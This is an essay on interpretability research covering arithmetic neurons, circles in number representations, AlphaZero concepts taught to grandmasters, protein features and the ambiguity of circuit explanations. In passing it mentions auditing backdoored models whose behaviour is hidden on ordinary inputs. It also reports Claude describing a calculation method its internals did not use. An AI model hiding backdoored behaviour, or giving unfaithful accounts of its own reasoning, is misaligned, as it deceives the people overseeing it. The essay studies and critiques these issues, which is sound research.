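*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but objects to the text on which it tested its neurons. The post notes that people wanted to reverse-engineer models to anticipate surprising behaviour, which tends to occur on surprising inputs. It asks for tests on random words, glitch tokens (rare tokens that make models behave oddly), jailbreaks, and prompts with invented patterns that the model has to learn as it reads. It also suggests checking whether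 people can predict more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from the prompt alone.

This objection is strong because Goodfire's evidence is mostly about strong activations on text similar to that in a large collection. On a jailbreak, a neuron might be strongly active for a reason its description doesn't include, or many weak activations might add up to something important. The Fellows' work on hidden behaviours partly answers the objection. Some of the models they audited had backdoors, which are meant to stay unnoticed on ordinary inputs, and comparing neurons helped to find them. But the auditor could compare each model with a version from before the fine-tuning, and there would be nothing to compare with if a behaviour arose during the original training.

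None of the three studies tested a domain where the model has learned things that people don't know. They used photographs of familiar objects and models trained largely on human writing, and they relied on people or language models to recognise what the neurons had in common. Their results therefore can't show how often large models use concepts that people lack, although they make it less likely that models commonly use such concepts when processing everyday text.

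The addition network shows how a unit could pass these tests under the wrong description. Suppose a neuron followed the cosine for the frequency k = 14. Its activation would exceed 0.92 for fifteen of the 113 numbers: 0, 8, 16, ..., 56 and 57, 65, 73, ..., 105. An agent could describe the neuron as having two related jobs, detecting multiples of 8 up to 56 and numbers one greater than a multiple of 8 from 57 upwards. This description would predict every strong activation, but it would leave out that the numbers lie on a circle and the neuron measures an angle.

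Goodfire has studied models that may contain knowledge specialists lack, but the structure it found there was in patterns across many neurons. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which Goodfire found as a clean curve in the activations of a model trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work). Someone who read that model one neuron at a time might have found a sensible label for every neuron along the curve without noticing the curve.

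## Do readable parts add up to an explanation of the whole?

Arithmetic is a good test because researchers have labelled thousands of the neurons that language models use for it, and anyone can check the answers. Some researchers interpret these neurons as a large collection of small rules, and others as a single method based on circles.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly on Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token and so produces the answer in a single step.

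To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on one problem, swapped in a single component's activation from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far this moved the model from the first answer towards the second. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the neurons in the later layers do most of the remaining computation. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average activation, the right answer kept 96% of its relative score. They then repeated the swaps for single neurons. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough, or about 3,200 neurons per operation.

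Many of these neurons follow a rule that a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules concern the remainder after a division, a pattern of digits, or two equal inputs. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to label neurons with these rules. If a rule covers k problems, the program finds the k problems on which a neuron has the strongest effect, and labels the neuron with that rule if the two lists overlap by at least 60%. The program gave 91% of the neurons at least one label.

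The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. The neuron in layer 24 raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. These two neurons are invented, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of both kinds. The first two neurons both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, and of these the third raises only the score of 158. If the three neurons add 2, 2 and 1 respectively, 158 gets 5, while 168 and 178 get 4.

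Every rule can apply as labelled and the answer can still be wrong, because the first neuron won't raise every number in its range by exactly the same amount. If it added 3.5 instead of 2 to the score for 168, that score would be 5.5, and the model would wrongly answer 168.

The model's real mistakes seem to be of roughly this kind. Nikankin and colleagues considered that the model might get some problems wrong because too few rules covered them. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, and the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. But the neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer on those problems.

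The labels seem to track something real, since removing all the neurons with a given label reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. But this is a weaker test than the one Nanda and colleagues used on the small addition network, where they replaced most of the neurons with a formula without reducing accuracy. Removing neurons shows that they contribute to the model's answers, but not that the labelled rules could replace them, and a neuron that overlaps 60% with its rule can still differ from it substantially.

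### A clock behind the rules

A neuron needs only approximate values of two numbers to respond when their difference is between 150 and 180. Responding when the difference ends in 8 is harder, because the last digit repeats every ten numbers. A circle is a natural way to represent a repeating value like this.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such circles in three models. The models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on what they call a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by combining angles, as the small addition network does. In GPT-J, an older open model, attention heads bring the helices of the two numbers being added to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

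Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a formula made from the line and the circles to the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total. When they ran the model with the fitted values in place of the real ones, it kept roughly 75% of its performance. They couldn't isolate the step in which the angles combine, and they think this method may be one of several that the models use at once.

Anthropic's attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a third description, in which two paths run in parallel. For 36 + 59, one path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had reported a similar division between approximate size and exact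 properties such as whether the answer is even.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this school method. According to Anthropic, a model learns to describe arithmetic from descriptions in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a different process. Claude's description is short and clear and predicts the right answers, but it could mislead a reader about the model's mistakes. The reader would expect errors in carrying, whereas two parallel paths would more naturally produce an answer with the right last digit and the wrong size.

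*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) partly reconciles the rules with the circles. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When they transferred the relevant activations from questions about months into ordinary additions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. They traced the adding to 28 neurons in one layer, and the model uses these same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

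The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8. The sum lands at 0 on the circle of 2 and at 4 on the circles of 5 and 10. The numbers 4, 14, 24 and so on all share these positions, so a larger circle has to supply the tens.

As in the small addition network, correct labels could hide the circles. Nikankin and colleagues' program might label a neuron on the circle of 10 "the result ends in 8" and one on the circle of 2 "the result is even". Someone reading 28 such labels could easily miss that they describe parts of one calculation.

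The circles are probably the better summary of addition in this model, but they may not fully explain it. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answers, and they studied only tasks that amount to addition. In division, some neurons promote a few unrelated results such as 4, 5 and 7, and it isn't obvious how circles would explain this.

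Another follow-up found that the labels are less stable than the neurons. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and stories. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms. But in Llama-3-8B, on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons got exactly the same kinds of label each time. A neuron can have several labels, and partial agreement was much higher, so the other 69.4% did not necessarily change function. Still, a list of rules compiled from symbols would partly misdescribe what the same neurons do on stories.

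The list also wouldn't show how much the form of a problem matters. The model solved 97% of the multiplications when they were written as code and 65% when they were written as stories. Naganna and colleagues could repair more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols by copying in the shared neurons' activations from a run where the model solved the same problem in another form. They conclude that the failures come from how active these neurons are, not from the model using different ones. That seems right, but the model had already found the answer in the successful run, so the copied activations may have transferred that answer. The experiment doesn't explain what went wrong in the failed run.

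The follow-ups from 2026 used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and had them answer directly. The strongest current models may do arithmetic quite differently, especially when they write out their steps first.

### Othello and orbits

Researchers have had a similar debate about Othello, a board game in which players flip lines of their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer network that researchers trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Linear probes could nevertheless read the position of every disc from its activations, once the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Changing this internal board changed the moves the network predicted. This suggested that the network had learned a model of the game.

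Later researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule might be that when a player takes a corner, an opposing disc on the next square flips. This is often true, but it fails if the line doesn't end in another of the player's discs. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses only a collection of such rules, although they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

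These findings are compatible, because the rules could be how the network computes the board. It is harder to tell whether the rules are copies of one general rule. A short program can use a loop to check every square and direction. A network of this kind can't loop over the board that way within a single pass, so it may need many copies of a rule even if it does exactly what the program does. One sentence can replace hundreds of entries on a list if the copies agree, but not if each has its own exceptions. Researchers might be able to tell which is true by comparing the rules, but not by counting them.

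Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network for a general rule without listing any small ones. They trained it on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict them very well. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like this, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

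Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it had learned rules of thumb that work for its original task. It may represent something like gravity that the extra training failed to use. Even so, "the network has learned Newton's law" would be a bad summary. Someone who relied on it would be right about the network's orbit predictions but wrong about its force predictions, and testing the network on more orbits would not reveal the error.

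### What does a summary have to preserve?

Nikankin and colleagues list 3,200 neurons for each of four operations in Llama3-8B, which makes 12,800 entries, although many neurons appear more than once. Checking one entry a minute would take a person about 27 working days. That person might agree with every label and still not know which problems the model gets wrong.

A useful summary has to let readers predict the model's answers to new problems and the conditions under which it is likely to fail. Counting the rules does neither. Among Llama-3-8B's shared neurons for addition, Naganna and colleagues counted 808 with a rule about the digits of the result, 596 with a rule about its remainder and 387 with a rule about its range. Nobody could use these counts to predict whether the model will get 47 + 85 right.

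Statistics about how much the rules contribute would be more useful. Suppose that 100 rules apply to a problem, that each gives the right answer an average lead of 0.1 over its nearest rival, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the total lead follows a bell curve. If the rules' contributions vary independently, the total lead averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the rival wins about 2.3% of the time. If the contributions are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 50 and the rival wins about 42% of the time, even though the rules' labels are the same.

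In a real model, the rules are unlikely to be independent. Nikankin and colleagues found that only a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the neurons, so one bad copy could give hundreds of rules the wrong input at once. The errors of individual neurons also combined in ARC's small network. Even an accurate estimate of the failure rate wouldn't show which problems the model gets wrong.

Some short summaries do much better. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the lengths were far apart and badly when they were close. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict a model's preference from two crude cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger.

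When a model judges whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, the number favors 110 cm and the unit favors 1.2 m. If the unit has more weight, the model will correctly choose 1.2 m. It will also wrongly choose 1.2 m over 130 cm, because the two cues favor the same answers as before. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, these cues explained 76% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, while the true difference in length explained only 2%. Changing the model's internal representation of the differences in number and unit also shifted its answers in the expected direction.

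This summary meets both requirements reasonably well, at least for a narrow task. But Sasaki and colleagues got it by deriving possible cues from the structure of the task and checking which ones fitted the model's behaviour and activations, not by condensing a list of neurons. They can't exclude other explanations, and the method depends on someone thinking of the right cues.

Feucht and colleagues also found when Llama-3.1-8B tends to fail. It answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the interval was at most a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed December. Its internal sum was often correct even when it gave the wrong month. The description "it adds correctly but has trouble converting totals above 12 into months" is far shorter than a list of rules and more useful to someone who wants to know when to distrust the model.

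### Is the list already a complete explanation?

Someone could object that there is nothing wrong with a long list. People can look up the clauses of a tax code that apply to a particular case without knowing the whole code by heart. If a model consists of thousands of rules, then the list is the explanation, and a short summary would describe a simpler model that doesn't exist. On this view, the only problem with 12,800 entries is their length, and an AI agent could search them for us.

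A complete list of rules could largely explain a single answer, such as why the model answered 158, by naming the rules that applied and how much each contributed. It could also explain a mistake afterward. But existing lists are not this complete. About 9% of the neurons on Nikankin and colleagues' list have no label, the rest match their labels only approximately, and the labels don't show how much each rule adds to each number.

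Adding all those amounts would fix the list, but using the list to predict an answer would then be much like running the model. The comparison with a tax code fails here because a clause usually either applies or doesn't, and the code often specifies which of two clauses takes precedence. In the model, hundreds of rules may apply at once, and a small difference in one of them can change the answer.

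A short explanation can let people predict what a model will do without running it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers and verified its algorithm and circuits, including rare edge cases, until it had no known failure modes. An edge case in addition might be 99,999 + 1, where the carry passes through every digit. Knowing that a model carries digits correctly is enough to work out that it will get this sum right, but someone with a list of 12,800 approximate rules would have to run the model to find out.

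## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

A language model does arithmetic with too many rules for a person to keep in mind, though most of them are easy to read. The pump network instead uses a single concept that engineers have no word for but might learn to recognize by ear. Researchers have tried to teach unfamiliar concepts to four of the world's best chess players.

### Looking for AlphaZero's concepts

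AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in the network for ideas that strong players might not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives a fuller account of the study and its weak points.

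They began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. They kept positions where two late versions of the program, both already better than any human player, chose different moves and the choice affected the stronger version's evaluation. This left 3,974 positions, and they searched each one for a concept.

In any position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that the program chooses and weaker lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept accounts for the choice and that the network represents it as a direction in its activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. They looked for a list of weights v, with the smallest possible total size, such that

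v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

where the dot stands for a weighted sum. The direction v then measures something that the better line consistently has more of. (If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.) Keeping the weights small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant activations.

Nobody supplies a label at this step, so the method could easily pick up noise. To check it, Schut and colleagues first tried it on familiar concepts. For a set of strategic themes, the inequalities held for about 92% of new examples. Pushing the network's activations along a theme's direction also improved its moves on puzzles about that theme.

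Many candidates were probably familiar ideas or specific to a single position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. In the examples they show, students learned faster this way than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

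The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then worked out the main directions in which each set of activations varied. A candidate passed if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately than the human ones, however many directions the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 1.7% of the original candidates passed both filters.

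"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The comparison represents human games by feeding their positions into AlphaZero's own network, so it doesn't examine what chess players know. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave the directions from those games an advantage. Schut acknowledges that judging novelty is partly subjective, because almost any new chess idea is related to known ones.

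### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

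Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the players went from solving 13 of the 52 puzzles to solving 24. According to Schut, they improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the thesis gives a standard error of 0.12. That can't be right, because the results vary too much. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of an improvement, but much weaker than the thesis's figure implies.

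One puzzle shows what the players were supposed to learn. White's natural move is to bring a bishop to e3, and the grandmaster chose it. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this makes it worth giving up White's queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". This player had failed all four puzzles on the concept beforehand and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

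Schut and colleagues describe this concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. Any strong player knows those ideas. Only the way AlphaZero combines and ranks them seems new, since it puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces than people do. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so the players' progress doesn't show that they learned a concept with no human counterpart.

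The study had no control group, and Schut acknowledges that it had no test on concepts the players hadn't studied. The players may simply have learned to look for the kind of move a chess engine would make. Schut doubts this had much effect, because top players already work with engines extensively. But someone who has just seen a dozen answers, many of them unnatural, has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next puzzle. The study did include a comparison with random positions for the student networks. It could have made a similar comparison for people by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test.

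Even with a control group, finding the right move would be weak evidence of understanding. On another concept, a grandmaster chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero before any teaching, but missed a queen move that was part of the plan. After the teaching, the same player got a puzzle on that concept wrong. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then rejected it, which counted as a mistake. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so they can overstate or understate how well a player grasps its plans. A better test might be to have players construct a new position where the idea works and a similar one where it fails.

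### Coining words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn an idea by looking at boards, but they need a name to discuss it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts, partly because familiar words encourage researchers to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation closely tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. With a name like this, the engineers would not have assumed that their feature meant "old pump".

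One objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues answer that people would find it very awkward to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and that without the word they couldn't form others such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that people can't understand AI without them. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

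Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a model's vocabulary in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They gave Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, a new word and trained only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example contained a question, a request that used the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted, and an answer of that kind. For one word, nearly all the example answers were a single sentence long. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, but they averaged about two when the request included this word.

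They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". The suggestion seemed unrelated to short answers, so they tested it by using "lack" in place of the new word, a check they call plug-in evaluation. When they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

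Gemma's longer descriptions of the new words usually did better than its one-word synonyms. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples, compared with 83% for the longer descriptions and 39% for the best synonyms. But Gemma could evidently use one new word much better than it could explain it. That word, which made Gemma use "like" very often, closed 103% of the gap, while the longer description closed only 32%.

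Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description has the right effect on a model, not whether it would help a person. "Lack" passes the test fairly well, but few people would guess that it stands for brevity. Natural language autoencoders have the same weakness. A description can also pass by causing a slightly different effect from the intended one. When Gemma described a word for incorrect answers, it mentioned truncated sentences and random characters. Such answers would score as wrong, but a person who read the description would learn about gibberish instead of mistakes.

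Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were human ones, so people could tell whether the descriptions were right. One exception was the concept of answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma to use a word for it but didn't test whether people could learn the concept.

### Features that match no known annotation

Biology offers many more candidates for unfamiliar concepts, which is presumably why the UK AI Security Institute proposed it, along with chess, as a place to stress-test interpretability. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with 10,420 features per layer on ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. They compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in the protein database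 Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural motifs, and fewer than 20% matched any of them. *RumiFold* (2026) reports a similar figure, 13.7%, for a different model and a much longer list of annotations.

The other 80% or more are not necessarily undiscovered biology. Simon and Zou found a cluster of features with no Swiss-Prot label and identified it as responding to glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that biologists already know. RumiFold's comparison could also miss known concepts, because it treats a missing annotation as evidence against a match.

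The number of matches also depends on how researchers count them. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to two positions in a region that is hundreds of amino acids long. If every amino acid in the region counts, the feature detects only 1.1% of them, but if each region counts once, it detects all the regions. Simon and Zou used the second method, which seems a fairer way to score very specific features.

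A looser method can give every feature a label. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions of all 16,384 features for a larger protein model. These descriptions don't mean that people understand 16,384 biological concepts, because a language model can nearly always find something to write.

Features can also be artefacts of the method. Simon and Zou repeated their analysis on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled, and none of the resulting features matched a biological annotation, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid. RumiFold's control, an untrained dictionary, matched 1.1%. These controls are good evidence that the matches reflect something learned in training. They don't help much with an unlabelled feature, because it has nothing to match.

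Researchers can still test a proposed description of an unlabelled feature on new proteins, or change the feature and see how the model's predictions change, which nobody has yet done for RumiFold's features. The most convincing test would be a laboratory experiment confirming something about the proteins that biologists didn't know, but by then they would understand the feature well enough to name it. The features that people are least able to understand are therefore the hardest to tell apart from artefacts.

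### Do human and machine concepts converge?

Researchers would have much less teaching to do if capable networks tended to arrive at human concepts on their own. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the world lends itself to certain summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", and that very different minds will discover them. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. Researchers can test this by checking whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. But two networks could score highly on this test by sharing concepts that people lack.

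Comparisons with human concepts give the convergence view some support. Schut and colleagues cite earlier research that found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features for 48.9% of 476 known biological concepts in a protein model with 3 billion parameters, but only 15 to 20% in one with 8 million. The larger model represents more of the concepts biologists know, but it may also represent more that they don't know, and testing for known concepts can't detect those.

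Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, say that greater scale won't close the gap. They argue that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen it, since people don't know how to do what those machines do. They also point to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mean nothing to people but drastically alter a model's output.

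Superhuman ability does not by itself show that a machine has concepts that people don't have. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person without using any concept that a schoolchild lacks. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as a possible source of superhuman ability, separate from new knowledge. Better performance widens the gap between human and machine concepts only to the extent that it depends on new concepts or new ways of using old ones. Chess seems to be a mixed case, because AlphaZero arrived at many human concepts but gives them different priorities. This finding is milder than Olah's 2019 conjecture that concepts become alien beyond human level. However, Schut and colleagues could have missed stranger concepts, since they looked only for single directions that they could teach.

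### Within a learner's reach

Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a concept can be taught only if it lies in the learner's zone of proximal development, which covers what the learner can do with help but not alone. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because AlphaZero's ideas might fall within their zone. An average club player would probably have learned much less from the same puzzles. The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts even grandmasters could learn, because it tested only those that had passed the filter for teachability. Some of AlphaZero's advantage can't be taught at all, because it can choose moves that require more calculation than a person can do during a game.

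Teaching these concepts is also slow. Four of the best players in the world worked on 13 concepts between them and improved on 8. A biologist learning one feature a day would need about 45 years to learn all 16,384 features of the larger protein model, and would still have to learn how they work together.

Suitable lessons may be harder to find outside chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins, notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also probably be dissatisfied if they couldn't fully explain their methods to colleagues. Explanation is a large part of a physicist's job, whereas a grandmaster can win a game without being able to explain the right move.

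The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, Newsroom America reports. He calls this the "dystopia of future science". It may already have happened. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an AI model that found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, although nobody understands why the design works.

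Krenn argues that new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions down into manageable chunks. People could then learn the chunks one at a time, if they could understand each one, but they would still have to put them back together, as with the labelled neurons for arithmetic.

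## Is there one correct explanation to find?

Krenn's idea of breaking a solution into chunks leaves open which chunks to choose, and the best choice may depend on why someone wants the explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) argued that researchers use "interpretability" for several different aims. These include deciding whether to trust a model, learning about causes in the world, and checking that a model's decisions are fair or that it will still work when conditions change. One of his examples is a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. This pattern in the data was presumably real, because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the risk" therefore explains the model's predictions well enough for someone who only wants to forecast deaths, but patients could die if a doctor relied on it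 to decide whom to treat first.

Lipton also distinguishes a model that a person can work through as a whole from one whose parts each have an intuitive meaning. The surname network, with its forty thousand readable rules, is only the second kind. He points out that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

People with different aims naturally want different explanations. It would be more troubling if several contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in the same network all met the same standard of success.

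### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first tried every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out the steps. They tested these placements by swapping activations between runs. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

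A second XOR network helps show why there are so many readings. In one of its circuits, the first neuron could mean "not both" (1 unless both inputs are 1) and the second "neither" (1 only if both inputs are 0), or the other way round. Both readings give the right answers, because XOR is 1 when "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0. The cut-offs that Méloux and colleagues list imply that each neuron has three levels of activation. It is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A cut-off below the middle level gives "not both", and one above it gives "neither". A more accurate description is that the activation falls as the number of 1s rises, but the search only allowed logic gates, so at least some of the contradictions come from this limited vocabulary and not from the network.

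The two readings also predict different results for an experiment. Suppose the network runs on the inputs 0 and 1, and an experimenter sets the first neuron to the activation it has when both inputs are 0. If the neuron means "not both", its value is still 1, so the output should stay at 1. If it means "neither", its value changes from 0 to 1, so the output should drop to 0. The search through circuits used only ordinary runs, so it couldn't distinguish the two readings.

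Swapping activations rules out many explanations but can leave more than one. In the same network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed the swapping test. Two of the four differ only in whether they name a step or its opposite, and the other two add a redundant step, so the explanations disagree much less than you would expect from the raw counts.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation. The numbers fell as they trained networks to compute more gates at once, up to about four, so spare capacity is probably part of the cause. Large language models have a great deal to fit in, so they might be less ambiguous, but nobody can list all their circuits to check. Even in a network that distinguished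 handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits.

Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which are based on different quantities but give the same predictions.

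### What does it take to implement an algorithm?

The swapping test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with an algorithm that has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

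B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

They also describe a small neural network for the same task. Its first two neurons compute ReLU(A₁ − A₂) and ReLU(A₂ − A₁). Both are zero if the inputs match, and otherwise one of them is 1. This gives a map from the network to the algorithm, in which B₁ is 1 whenever the first two neurons are equal. The next two neurons correspond to B₂ in the same way. The network's output is zero when C is 1 and positive when C is 0.

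Suppose the network runs on 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, so C is 1. Someone then replaces the activations of the first two neurons with their activations for 1, 0, 0, 0. In the algorithm, this corresponds to setting B₁ to 0 and leaving B₂ at 1, which makes C 0. The network's output does become positive. If the network and the algorithm agree for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report the percentage for which the two agree, called interchange-intervention accuracy.

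The result depends heavily on which maps are allowed. In another of Geiger and colleagues' circuits, the variable D₁ is the same as B₁, but D₂ already holds the final answer, and the circuit never separately computes whether A₃ equals A₄. Yet D₁ equals D₂ exactly when A₃ equals A₄, so a map that defines B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" can translate the circuit into the original algorithm by adding a step that the circuit doesn't perform.

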